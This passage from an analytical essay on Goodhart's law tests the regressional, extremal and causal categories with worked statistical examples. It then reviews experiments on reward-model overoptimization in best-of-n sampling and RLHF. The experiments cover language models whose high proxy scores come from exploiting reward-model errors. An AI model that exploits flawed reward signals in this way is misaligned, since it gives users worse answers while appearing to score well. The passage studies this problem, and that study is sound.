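The fall can also begin before the regulator reaches unfamiliar territory. For error that follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for when further selection becomes counterproductive. Even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14 per cent of cases can do harm. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is nearly half. A regulator who has seen a few hundred cases has seen dozens in the top 14 per cent, so a fall that starts there is hard to attribute to cases outside the reference distribution.

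### An error in two parts

With heavy-tailed error, the presence of noise does not by itself determine the direction of the goal curve. A defender of the two categories could still call all of this regressional and reserve the extremal category for something else, but that reply is harder to defend with a simpler kind of error.

Suppose a scholarship fund ranks candidates by their exam marks. The fund cares about how much each candidate has learned, which is the goal G and has a standard normal distribution. Each mark is G plus an error that is independent of G. For 999 scripts in 1,000, the error is ordinary luck with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining script goes through a damaged scanner that misreads upwards as often as downwards, and the error has a standard deviation of 10.

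The expected goal is m/2 if a working scanner read the script, as in the ordinary normal case, and m/101 if the damaged one did, because nearly all the variation in its marks is error. The goal curve averages these two values, weighting each by how likely it is that that type of scanner produced the mark.

| Mark m | Chance that the damaged scanner produced it | Average goal if all scanners worked | Actual average goal |
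|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.0 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 6% | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 49% | 3.0 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 96% | 3.5 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 4.0 | 0.08 |

The curve is almost straight up to a mark of 4, peaks at about 5.1 and has practically collapsed by 7. If the fund gives a scholarship to everyone with a mark above 4, the winners' average goal value is 1.94. If it raises the cutoff to 6, the average drops to 0.24, because about 96 per cent of the winners owe their marks to the damaged scanner. Only about one candidate in 3,500 scores above 6, and a fund that had checked 1,000 past candidates would have a better than one in three chance of having seen no misread scripts.

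This case fits both of Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definitions. The effect is regressional because the fund selects for noise. It is also extremal because raising the cutoff takes the fund into a region "where old relationships no longer hold". Below 4, each extra mark goes with half a unit of learning. Around 6, each extra mark goes with less learning, and a typical high mark comes from a mechanical fault instead of study and luck.

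The damaged scanner produces the extremal collapse even without ordinary luck. If the other 999 scripts measured learning exactly, the average goal would be 2.97 at a mark of 3 and 3.15 at a mark of 4, but only 0.25 at a mark of 5. The scanner's misreadings also fit the regressional definition, because they are error, and selecting on the mark selects for that error along with the goal. The two categories therefore overlap in this case, since a single mechanism satisfies both definitions.

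Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the regressional effect, which adds normally distributed noise to the goal, seems to be an illustration rather than a definition, since they call it a "simple model". Treating it as the definition could help keep the categories apart, because a mixture of two normal distributions with different spreads is not itself normal, so the scanner would not be regressional. But that definition would be too narrow. It would also exclude the lambs' two faulty scales, whose errors had nothing to do with the lambs' weights, and any other random error that is even slightly non-normal.

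The other option is to deny that the case is extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant explain a change in regime as a process that differs from one region to another. The damaged scanner handles one script in 1,000 among weak and strong candidates alike, so in that sense nothing differs between regions. Only the probability that the scanner was involved changes with the mark. This reading is consistent, but the relation between proxy and goal clearly does change, so the reading abandons the idea that an extremal effect is a change in that relation. Their rule for omitted causes doesn't settle the matter either. Under it, a fund that expected normal errors has a case of model insufficiency, while one that knew about the scanner has a regressional problem, as with the two farmers.

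The theorem about tails does not separate the two effects here either. Very large errors from the damaged scanner still become rare as quickly as normal errors do, so the two-part error counts as light-tailed and the average goal must eventually grow without limit. The goal curve does rise again after its lowest point near a mark of 8, but only by about 0.01 per mark. To match the 1.94 it got with a threshold of 4, the fund would have to raise the threshold to nearly 200, which fewer than one candidate in 10⁸⁰ would pass. The theorem is correct about the limit, but the fund faces a collapse in the average goal for any number of candidates that could exist.

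The curve also has three stretches, but the unity argument provides names for only two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar shape in numerical calculations with log-normal error, where the goal rises, falls and then rises above its earlier peak, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. It isn't obvious what to call the second rise, because the regulator is further from ordinary cases than ever, yet more selection is helping again.

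### What the goal curve leaves out

The scanner example shows that the two verbal definitions overlap, but not that the two categories always describe the same thing. To establish that, the unity argument relies on its first premise, that everything relevant shows up in the goal curve. That premise fails in at least two ways.

The same goal curve can describe very different selections. If the goal and the error are independent and identically distributed with a finite mean, then by symmetry each accounts for half of the proxy on average, so the goal curve is the straight line m/2, where m is the proxy value, whatever the shape of the distribution. If both are normal, each usually supplies roughly half of a high score. If both are heavy-tailed, as Thomas and Kwa point out, a high score comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, with equal probability. For example,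 when the probability density is proportional to e^(−√|x|) and the proxy value is 400, an even split of 200 and 200 is about 4,000 times less likely than a split in which one component supplies all 400.

The average is the same in both cases, so the goal curve shows the same shortfall, but a regulator would notice the difference. A hospital that hires the single surgeon with the highest rating gets someone moderately good in the normal case. In the heavy-tailed case, it gets either a brilliant surgeon or an average one, and it can't tell which from the rating.

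The other is that the same joint distribution can come from different processes. Suppose the fund's scanners all work, but one candidate in 1,000 studied under a foreign syllabus. Some of these syllabuses match the exam closely and others don't match it at all, so these candidates' marks vary around their true learning with a standard deviation of 10. Every number in the table stays the same. A statistician who had the marks and the true learning of a million candidates, but no other information, couldn't tell which process had produced them.

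The fund could find out quite easily whether the scanner or the syllabus was at fault by scanning the top scripts again on a working machine. The second scan would correct nearly all the false winners if the scanner was at fault, but would match the first if the syllabus was. The verbal definitions also fit the two cases differently. The foreign candidates are a different kind of case from the ones the fund knows, which is what the extremal definition describes, while the misread candidates are ordinary people whose scripts were scanned badly.

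The unity argument therefore shows that one mathematical description covers both effects, but not that they have one cause. A leak and an open tap can produce the same chart of a tank's water level and still be different faults. But this reply also raises a problem for the defender of two categories. If the difference between the scanner and the syllabus is what makes one regressional and the other extremal, then data on proxy and goal values alone can't show where one category ends and the other begins.

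### Close to the ordinary cases and far from them

Heavy-tailed error is also a problem for the idea that extremal effects begin when the regulator moves too far from the reference distribution, because that distance can be measured in more than one way. Kwa and colleagues study a measure used in training language models. Developers train a model to give answers that score well on a learned estimate of quality, and they penalize it for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They hope the estimate stays accurate as long as the model stays close to its starting point.

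Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy has a heavy tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy value while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. If the goal has a light tail, such a model's average goal value is no higher than the original's in the limit as the divergence approaches 0.

A model can raise the average proxy value while staying close to the original distribution by producing rare cases with enormous errors. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. If the model raises the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1 per cent, the average proxy value rises by about 15 and the divergence is about 0.15. If it instead raises the probability of errors above 100,000 to 0.01 per cent, the average proxy value rises by the same 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024. With still rarer and larger errors, the divergence can keep shrinking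 while the gain in the proxy stays the same.

Whether this counts as extremal depends on the measure of distance. The model is close to the ordinary cases in KL divergence, since 9,999 of its 10,000 answers are of the usual kind, but the remaining answer has a proxy value far outside anything a person has seen. Quantilization, which chooses at random from the top fraction f of trusted options, would rule the model out because it never makes an option more than 1/f times as likely as before. With f at 1 per cent, the maximum is 100 times, whereas the huge errors in the second example become 100 billion times as likely.

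Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will necessarily find such a model, since low-divergence solutions are one of many kinds that score well. They think it more likely that the proxy value and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the goal could still improve.

### Error that depends on the domain

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised the use of mathematics but objected to the assumption of independence. The reviewer wrote that Goodhart's law usually worries people because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but in a world with far more lifeless copies of faces than actual people, they would be no evidence of happiness. An expert can usually judge whether a research proposal is good by reading it, unless it contains extremely clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect this to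 "behave like independent random noise at all".

If errors are independent, they have the same distribution for good cases as for bad ones, which excludes domains where bad cases are systematically overrated. If the extremal category is meant for such domains, a model with independent error can't contain a real example of it, however far the model's goal curve falls. This is a reply to both the unity argument and the post.

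Thomas and Kwa had already said that independence would fail in practice. They expected that more complicated plans would tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, so both the goal and the error would vary more among those plans. In other cases the dependence might help. For instance, a formal mathematical proof can be excellent and also easy to check.

Their post sets as an exercise the proof that independence guarantees a minimum. Suppose that the regulator keeps every case with M ≥ t, and look first at only the cases whose error has some particular value e. Because the error is independent of the goal, these cases have the same distribution of goal values as the whole population. They pass the threshold if G ≥ t − e, so selection removes the ones with the lowest goal values and keeps the rest. Removing the lowest values from a group cannot reduce its average, and therefore

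E[G | M ≥ t, ε = e] = E[G | G ≥ t − e] ≥ E[G]

This holds for every e. The average of G over all the selected cases is a weighted average of these numbers, so it cannot be below E[G] either. If selection above a threshold lowers the regulator's average G, the error must depend on the goal.

The result also covers regulators who don't use a strict threshold, as long as a higher proxy value never reduces a case's chance of being selected, because any such rule amounts to a mixture of thresholds. The guarantee does not cover the goal curve, which describes cases that share a single proxy value. For example, the lambs whose readings were 8 kg above average were lighter than average, but the farmer who kept every lamb in the top half of readings still got an average flock, as the proof requires.

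Very little dependence is needed to break the guarantee. Suppose half of a publisher's submissions are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of −1. Its readers rate good manuscripts correctly, but they overrate half of the bad ones by 4 points and underrate the other half by 4. Good manuscripts therefore get a rating of 1, and bad ones get either 3 or −5. The ratings are right on average for each kind, and their correlation with quality across all submissions is about 0.33. If the publisher rejects only the manuscripts rated −5, the average goal value rises from 0 to 0.33. If it accepts only those rated 3, every book it publishes is bad, and the average falls to −1.

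If the readers misjudged every manuscript by 4 points in either direction, including the good ones, the top quarter would all be good manuscripts rated 5. Rating the good manuscripts more accurately ruins the publisher's selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an extreme case of the same idea. In most of their paper the error is independent of the goal, but they drop this assumption in one theorem. There, the error still averages 0 and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier at lower goal values. As the selection threshold rises, a growing share of the selected cases comes from the worst part of the population, and their average goal value falls towards minus infinity.

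*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops independence throughout and reverses a lesson from the independent case. The goal is never negative and starts with an average of 1, and cases with small goal values tend to have large errors. For high thresholds m, the average goal among the selected cases is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹

where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger when the error's tail is lighter. With b equal to 3, doubling the threshold divides the average goal by four, and with b equal to 4, it divides it by eight. Lighter tails thus make the goal fall faster. Under independence, lighter tails were what protected the regulator, so knowing the tail of the error is not enough to predict the outcome without also knowing how the error is related to the goal.

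### Independence as a border

These results suggest replacing the disputed border with a clearer one, under which an effect is regressional if the error is independent of the goal and extremal if it is not. The two categories would then be mutually exclusive by definition. This border would also capture the reviewer's concern about domains. It can be partially tested, since a regulator can infer that the error is not independent of the goal if the selected cases have a lower average goal value than the population.

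A result below the starting average shows that the error depends on the goal, but a regulator who hasn't done worse than that average can't conclude that the error is independent. In the circle example, the boundary makes the error depend on the goal, yet the average goal falls only to its starting value of 0.

The border also needs a correction for the proxy's scale before it can be used, because otherwise a change of units could change an effect's category. Garrabrant's standard example of a purely regressional effect is a normal distribution in which proxy and goal each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance of the goal with the error M − G is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the error depends on the goal and the example would count as extremal. Dividing every proxy value by 0.8 fixes this. The new proxy equals the goal plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75,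 and it ranks all the cases as before.

If the border allows for rescaling, every normal distribution with a positive correlation counts as regressional. This agrees with Garrabrant and covers the correlated normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, in which the goal and the error have variances a and b and covariance c. The average goal above a high threshold then grows in proportion to the threshold, at a rate of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), so dependence between the goal and the error changes the rate but keeps the relationship linear. Majka and El-Mhamdi state this result for a goal with a larger variance than the error, which ensures that the rate is positive.

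In other cases, the border fits the original definitions less well. The publisher's ratings have dependent error, so its failure would be extremal. But a quarter of all submissions get the fatal rating of 3, so that rating is a familiar part of the reference distribution. More ordinary measures have the same problem. If a scale is typically wrong by 2 per cent in either direction, its errors are larger for heavier lambs, and no change of units makes them independent of weight. Every use of that scale would then involve an extremal effect, even when a farmer is choosing between two average lambs.

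A further example from Kwa and colleagues shows that such dependence can look very unlike an extreme region. The goal is standard normal, and the proxy is unbiased at every goal value. If the error were independent of the goal, with a standard deviation of 2, the average goal would rise by 0.2 for each unit of the proxy, without limit. Now suppose that the error occurs only when the goal is between −1 and 1, and that the proxy is exact everywhere else. The correlation between proxy and goal improves from about 0.45 to 0.52, but at high thresholds nearly all the selected cases have mediocre goal values and large errors, so the average goal stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The limit is actually 1, because cases with goal values just below 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high threshold, but they are right that growth stops.

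The damaged scanner could defensibly be classed as regressional instead, since its errors have nothing to do with how much a candidate has learned. But Garrabrant's advice for regressional effects would then no longer be safe. A fund that followed it by choosing a candidate with a mark of 8 over one with a mark of 5 would, on average, give up about 2.3 units of learning.

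## What experiments on reward models show about telling the two apart

The scholarship fund's table compares the proxy with the goal over thousands of cases, which a real regulator can seldom do. Researchers who work with language models can come close, because they can generate as many answers as they want and score each one twice. The proxy in these experiments is a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a model to predict such choices.

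The simplest way to optimize for this score is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This is pure selection, and a larger n means stronger optimization. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

### A reward model in place of the goal

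People are too slow and expensive to judge as many answers as such a comparison needs, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its "gold" score as the goal. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

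They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the original language model's answers and the optimized ones. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n they tried. Their formulas use its square root, d. As d increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If R is the gold score, with the average before optimization set to 0, the curves that fitted best were:

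Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Results for single questions are less regular than these averages. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, a 12-million-parameter proxy rated "A sponge" the best of 10 answers, and it had a gold score of 0.48. The answer the proxy chose from 100 was about tornadoes and had a gold score of −0.34, while the one it chose from 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.55. These scores are not enough to tell whether the proxy overrated the tornado answer by chance or because the answer was unlike the proxy's training data.

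### What α and β are supposed to measure

Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional effect and β mainly to the extremal one. They start from a proxy that equals the goal plus independent noise. If goal and noise are both normal with mean 0, then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ε))

This is the straight line from the earlier sections, for any ratio of variances. The paper also shows that it holds approximately for a normal goal when the noise stays within a narrow range. Since the line never turns down, the gold score should rise whenever the proxy score does.

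The average proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so noise of this kind would make the gold score grow in proportion to d too, but more slowly. The paper therefore interprets the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional effect. A quick calculation supports this linear relationship, at least for best-of-n. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages between 1.28 and 1.35 times d for every n from 2 to 60,000, so normal noise would produce an almost straight line with β close to 0.

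The bend in the gold curve needs another explanation, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" favours the idea that the proxy fails outside its training distribution. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and continues to do so at lengths where more text no longer improves the answer. According to the paper, such failures probably account for most of β, which shrank smoothly as the reward models got larger.

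But Gao and colleagues also mention another possibility, that the noise may not fit their model's assumptions. The damaged scanner produces noise of this kind. If the scholarship fund picks the candidate with the highest mark out of n, the winner's average goal value rises to about 1.85 when n is around 350, then falls to 1.7 at n = 1,000 and 0.2 at n = 60,000. This rise and fall lies within the range that Gao and colleagues tested, and it comes entirely from independent random error. A researcher who fitted their best-of-n formula to the fund's results would get a positive β.

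The fitted terms are also less cleanly separated than the two names suggest. When Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to the average proxy score, they got a nonzero β there too, though a much smaller one, so the proxy score was not exactly proportional to d either. Some of the bend in the gold score may therefore come from the proxy score rising more slowly, without any change in the relation between the two scores.

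In the reinforcement learning formula, the split between α and β depends on the unit of distance. Converting the KL divergence from nats to bits makes every d 1.2 times as large, and refitting the same curve adds 0.18 to the ratio of α to β. This moves part of the supposed extremal effect into the regressional term, although the answers and their scores haven't changed. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem because αd and βd² keep the same values in any unit.

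One possible test of the regressional reading is to compare equally accurate proxies, which should contain about the same amount of noise. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies which predict the gold labels equally well also withstand optimization equally well. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which treats the regressional effect as the most fundamental cause of overoptimization, found clearly different amounts of overoptimization among proxies of similar accuracy. This difference doesn't require an extremal mechanism, because two proxies can make equally many mistakes overall while one makes more of them among the highest scores, and only those mistakes matter when n is large.

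### Retraining the proxy

Developers often retrain the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning, using new preferences about the language model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this practice. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β are the same in every round. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

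R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. Four rounds, for example, add about 1.39βd. If α stands for the regressional effect, retraining can't reduce it. But the derivation assumes that α stays constant, so it isn't evidence that random error and distribution failure respond differently to retraining. The researchers expected the formula to break down once the rounds became short enough.

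Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did four rounds of such retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold scorer had 7 billion parameters and their proxies had 70 million or 160 million. After the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive in the later rounds. The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues compare whole curves and don't divide the improvement between α and β.

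One version of their experiment comes close to separating the two effects. They trained each new proxy only on the latest batch of preferences, so only the source of the data changed, not the amount. This alone prevented much of the collapse at large distances, which suggests that the first proxy had failed on answers unlike its training data. In every round, the proxy and gold score distributions also drifted apart again when the language model moved far from the answers in that round's data. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked even better.

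Random error could also explain much the same improvement, because new labels for the latest answers correct whatever errors the previous round exploited. Averaging the scores of several proxies might distinguish the two explanations, since it should partly cancel random errors but not failures the proxies share. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging over all rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest proxy alone. With the larger proxies, it came close to the results of pooling the data. But the averaged proxies had trained on different batches, so they differed in more than their random errors.

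### How heavy the tails are

If reward models had heavy-tailed errors, those errors could explain the falling gold score without a separate extremal mechanism. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Kwa and colleagues then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail thins out.

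Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed. An outlier made Starling's scores for random strings ambiguous, but they were compatible with a light tail. Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

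These are tails of scores, because there was no gold scorer to reveal the errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score is strong evidence of a light-tailed error, since a heavy tail in the error would normally show up in the score. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the gold score should keep growing, but in the OpenAI experiments it fell. They think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the goal, perhaps because answers that exploit the proxy activate features that count as bad under the goal.

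The two studies give some support to the idea that simple random noise is not the full explanation, but the inference has several gaps. The OpenAI proxies and the open models are different systems, and Kwa and colleagues allow that the OpenAI proxies may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models. Their theorem also concerns the limit of optimization. At finite n, results can get worse even when errors are light-tailed and independent, as the fund's do with the damaged scanner once n passes about 350. Even if the error does depend on the goal, it may do so among ordinary answers as well as in unfamiliar regions.

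It is also hard to explain best-of-n by the tail of a score, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. Replacing every score s with eˢ turns a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed one, but best-of-n still picks the same answer. Whether the tail is light or heavy therefore matters for best-of-n only if the error is independent of the goal on the chosen scale. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail for each question from scores between 0 and 1, by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − s). Its results are not comparable with those for Starling and Pythia, which use raw scores.

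In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the spread of the highest scores predicts where a limit on n would help. They tested 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per question. The spread predicted no better than chance. A good predictor was whether the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average, which can't be determined from the scores alone. The share of answer pairs that the reward model ranked correctly was about as good a predictor.

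### Normal errors of unequal size

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes how the error could depend on the goal without any heavy tail or unfamiliar region. It considers questions with a correct answer and treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. Correct answers have the advantage when n is small because of their higher average. As n grows, the wider spread of incorrect answers matters more, and eventually the highest-scoring answer is almost always incorrect.

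They estimate that the two maxima draw level at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for incorrect. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small difference in spread can therefore decide whether an experiment that stops at n = 60,000 observes a fall.

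Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, as the theory requires for accuracy to fall. They also built a stopping rule. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, without knowing which answers are correct, and stops sampling when n passes the estimated n*. Where plain best-of-n got worse with more samples, this rule achieved higher accuracy with fewer samples. They tested the rule on scores from the reward model that showed such falls especially often.

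The success of that rule matters for the border between regressional and extremal effects because the rule predicts the fall from ordinary scores. The regulator is interpolating, so the effect would be regressional by the comparison in *Embedded Agency*, but it would be extremal by the test of whether the error depends on the goal.

In simulations, Gui and colleagues confirmed that normally distributed errors of unequal size can make the goal fall, not just stop it from rising. They spread the goal evenly over a range about 3.5 wide and made the errors largest for the worst options. In four of six settings, the average goal value fell significantly before n reached 512, by as much as 1.94, which left it below the average for a random choice. In one of those four settings, 82.8 per cent of pairs were still ranked correctly.

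Some real reward models also did worse than random choice. In six of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. For three of the six, the share of correct programs was already lower at n = 2 than with random choice. By n = 32, it had fallen by 17.1 percentage points for one, 7.6 for another, and 16.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, apparently the one whose light tails Kwa and colleagues had measured.

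Independent error can't explain these losses. The previous section showed that results can't fall below the starting average when error is independent, and that guarantee also covers best-of-n. But these failures are also hard to call extremal, because the proxy was already misleading when picking the better-scoring of just two answers, which is not an extreme case.

### Changing only what the reward model reads

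An experimenter can test failure outside the training distribution more directly by keeping the answers fixed and changing the reward model's input. Gui and colleagues did this by having a reward model called Tulu score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems under four conditions.

| What Tulu read with each answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Loss of correct answers from best n to n = 256 |
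|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Nothing | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| A masked question | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points |
| A shuffled question | 61% | 16 | 1.0 point |

Only the loss of 6.0 points, which occurred when the question was left out, was statistically significant. The early peak and later fall match what an extremal account predicts for an unfamiliar input, but masking the question, which hides the same information, caused no significant fall. Leaving the question out also changed the chat format in which Tulu received the answer, and Gui and colleagues regard this as an important confound. A second reward model, Skywork, showed no significant fall in any of the four conditions.

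Without the question, Tulu also ranked far fewer pairs correctly, so its ordinary mistakes probably increased along with any special failure among the top scores. The input was equally unusual for all 256 answers, including those with low scores. Under the condition from Garrabrant's post that optimization must produce the mismatch, Tulu's failure would therefore not be extremal, even if the unfamiliar input caused it.

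## Causal effects: the difference between selecting and intervening

Best-of-n sampling can go wrong in several ways, but none is causal in Garrabrant's sense, because the user receives an answer the language model had already written and nobody has changed it to raise its score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for this. If the regulator samples a case that happens to have a high proxy value instead of acting to raise the value, a causal effect goes away and the other three effects remain. Garrabrant's example of a setting safe from causal effects is a developer who picks the algorithm that did best on some test inputs. That algorithm may have done well by luck, but picking it doesn't change how well it works.

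Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a problem in which an agent can either select on a proxy or intervene on it. A dog wants to walk in the sun. High air pressure usually brings sun, and a barometer reads the pressure correctly nine times out of ten. The barometer also has a button that makes it read high in the next period, whatever the pressure. The dog can wait for a high reading, which is selection, or press the button, which is an intervention. In the simpler of Ashton's two set-ups, the walk is sunny 82 per cent of the time after a genuine high reading, but only 50 per cent of the time after a press, the same as with no barometer.

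### One shared cause, four operations

Manheim and Garrabrant mention two school tests whose scores are correlated partly because both reward a general skill at taking tests. Let C be that skill, M a pupil's mark in a mock exam, and G the mark in the real exam, which is what the school cares about:

M = C + a

G = C + b

C, a and b are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The two marks have a correlation of 0.5, and the goal curve is E[G | M = m] = m/2.

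If the school selects pupils who got 4 in the mock, they average 2 in the real exam, because a mark of 4 is on average half skill and half luck. If a teacher instead writes 4 on every mock paper, the average in the real exam stays at 0. The mark no longer depends on C, so it carries no information about C. If the school trains every pupil until C is exactly 2, both marks average 2, but the correlation between them falls to 0 because C, the only thing they share, no longer varies. If the school instead marks the mock more generously, adding 4 to every paper, the average in the real exam stays at 0 and the correlation stays at 0.5.

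| What the school does | Average M | Average G | Is it ineffective or harmful? | Does the relation collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects pupils with M = 4 | 4 | 2 | No | No, the goal curve stays the same |
| Sets M to 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Sets C to 2 | 2 | 2 | No | Yes, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Adds 4 to every M | 4 | 0 | Yes | The correlation survives, but the goal curve moves to (m − 4)/2 |

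Writing 4 on every exam paper is a failure under both of the paper's accounts of a Goodhart effect. Training the pupils is a failure only if "Goodhart effect" refers to the statistical relation. The training helped the pupils, but it also made the mock exam useless for selecting among them. Before the training, pupils chosen for scoring two marks above average in the mock exam scored one mark above average in the real exam. Afterwards, choosing pupils this way gains nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant warn of this when they say that further selection may be less effective, even though the outcome need not be worse than with no optimization.

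In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, grue_slinky prefers a narrower meaning, under which optimizing through the proxy has to fail by more than the imperfect correlation would predict. This excludes the selected pupils, whose average of 2 is what the goal curve predicts, and the trained pupils, but it still includes both kinds of tampering with the marks. *Constructing Goodhart* takes a similar view of selection. It argues that if the proxy differs from the goal only by unrelated noise, more of the proxy still brings more of the goal on average, so a Goodhart effect requires much stronger assumptions. It recommends studying the law on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

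The mathematical grades of damage don't cover interventions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* models optimization as conditioning on a high proxy value, which is selection by definition. Extending the grades in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to the teacher who writes in the marks gives the weak grade at every value of M, because setting M to 4 or to 400 neither helps nor harms the pupils.

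### Three subtypes and their lookalikes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal category by the variable on which the regulator acts.

- In a **shared cause intervention**, the regulator sets something that affects both proxy and goal, as the school does when it trains C.
- In an **intermediary intervention**, the regulator sets a variable on the path from the goal to the proxy. Suppose a school wants children to read, and uses the library's count of loans as its proxy. If it orders every child to borrow five books a week, the count goes up and no longer shows who reads.
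- In **metric manipulation**, the regulator sets the proxy itself and affects nothing else, like the teacher with the mock papers or the dog with the button.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* doesn't obviously cover the shared cause subtype. It defines causal Goodhart as cases where intervening on the proxy may fail to intervene on the goal, and in its model the regulator raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Training C, the shared cause, raises both the proxy and the goal. The joint paper can include this subtype only because it defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relation between the two.

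The paper then describes some cases that look causal but are not. In each of them the regulator has the causes wrong and merely selects. If he believes that mock marks cause real marks and overlooks C, he has made a causal mistake, but the mistake costs him nothing when he picks pupils with a mark of 4. He expects an average of 2 and gets 2. If he acts on the same belief by writing in the marks, he expects 2 and gets 0. An overlooked intermediary works similarly: the loan count is noisier than he thought, because some readers buy their books, and under selection this gives him a worse regressional effect or an extremal one. (The paper's remaining lookalike, the omitted cause, is the one that divided the two farmers.)

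So a single false belief can lead to a regressional, an extremal or a causal effect, depending on what the regulator does with it. The categories are mutually exclusive here if they classify operations, but not if they classify errors. No one can both set a pupil's mark and leave it as it was, but the regulator makes the same mistake in all three cases, and a statistician would correct it each time by including C in the model.

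In the shared cause subtype, selecting and intervening can produce the same distribution. Suppose that one school trains all its pupils to C = 2, while another admits only applicants who already have C = 2. In this model nothing else influences C, so the marks at the two schools have the same joint distribution, with both averages at 2 and a correlation of 0. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the training a causal effect, but they write that selection at a fixed value of the shared cause "resembles extremal Goodhart, since the regime changed". The categories are distinguished here only by how the pupils came to have C = 2.

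Garrabrant's test, which is to check what happens when the regulator samples by the proxy, doesn't separate the schools very well either. Sampling by M leaves the relation intact, but sampling by C destroys it as thoroughly as training does.

Other writers use "causal" to describe the structure of the problem rather than the act of intervening. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that a system that learns from data without knowing the causal structure behind them can end up with a proxy that is misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three structures, including the ordinary case of a hidden common cause. Learning a proxy from data requires no intervention, so under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, at least some of these misalignments would only look causal.

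### Whether causal effects include regressional ones

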